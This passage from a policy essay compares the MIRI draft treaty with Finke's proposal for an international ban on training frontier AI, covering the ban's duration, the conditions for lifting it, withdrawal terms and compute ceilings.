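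A period without accidents would be poor evidence for lifting the ban too. It would show that the permitted systems were fairly safe, but not that more powerful ones would be. Relying on such evidence would also give anyone who wanted to keep the ban a reason to cause an incident.

Finke recommends a five-year ban, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member states would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree by the deadline, they could extend the ban by two years or end it. Finke's assumptions differ from those of Scher and colleagues, since his example limits training computation but does not restrict research.

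The two plans favour different governments in a deadlock. The MIRI draft has no expiry date and can be changed only if the United States and China agree, so if they disagree about safety, the ban stays, as the more cautious government wants. Under Finke's plan, the ban ends after five years unless the members extend it, which favours whichever government is most eager to resume. Someone who thinks lifting the ban too early would kill everyone should prefer the MIRI rule. But under that rule, either government could keep a safe and useful technology from the whole world because the ban suited it.

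Neither plan gives the rest of the world much say. Other members of the MIRI agreement could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the Executive Council could ignore. Finke would let the signatories decide, and in his example these are China and the members of NATO. Most people live in other countries, but they would share both the risk and the lost benefits.

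States can also leave before a ban ends. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. His main worry is that a country outside the treaty might catch up while its members waited. Four months would give the remaining members very little time. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a departing state that already had 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, so the others would have to prepare their response before the notice expired.

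The MIRI draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence, so the prohibition would in effect still apply to it. These terms rule out the route North Korea took when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. They may also deter some governments from joining, and no clause can force a great power to hand over its chips once it has decided to leave.

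It would probably be safest to lift the ban gradually. Members might raise the ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, study the new models for a year or two, and then decide whether to raise it again. At each step they would have to judge from tests on weaker systems whether somewhat stronger ones would be safe, and stop in time if they were wrong. That would require reliable warning signs, and members adopted the ban because they had none.
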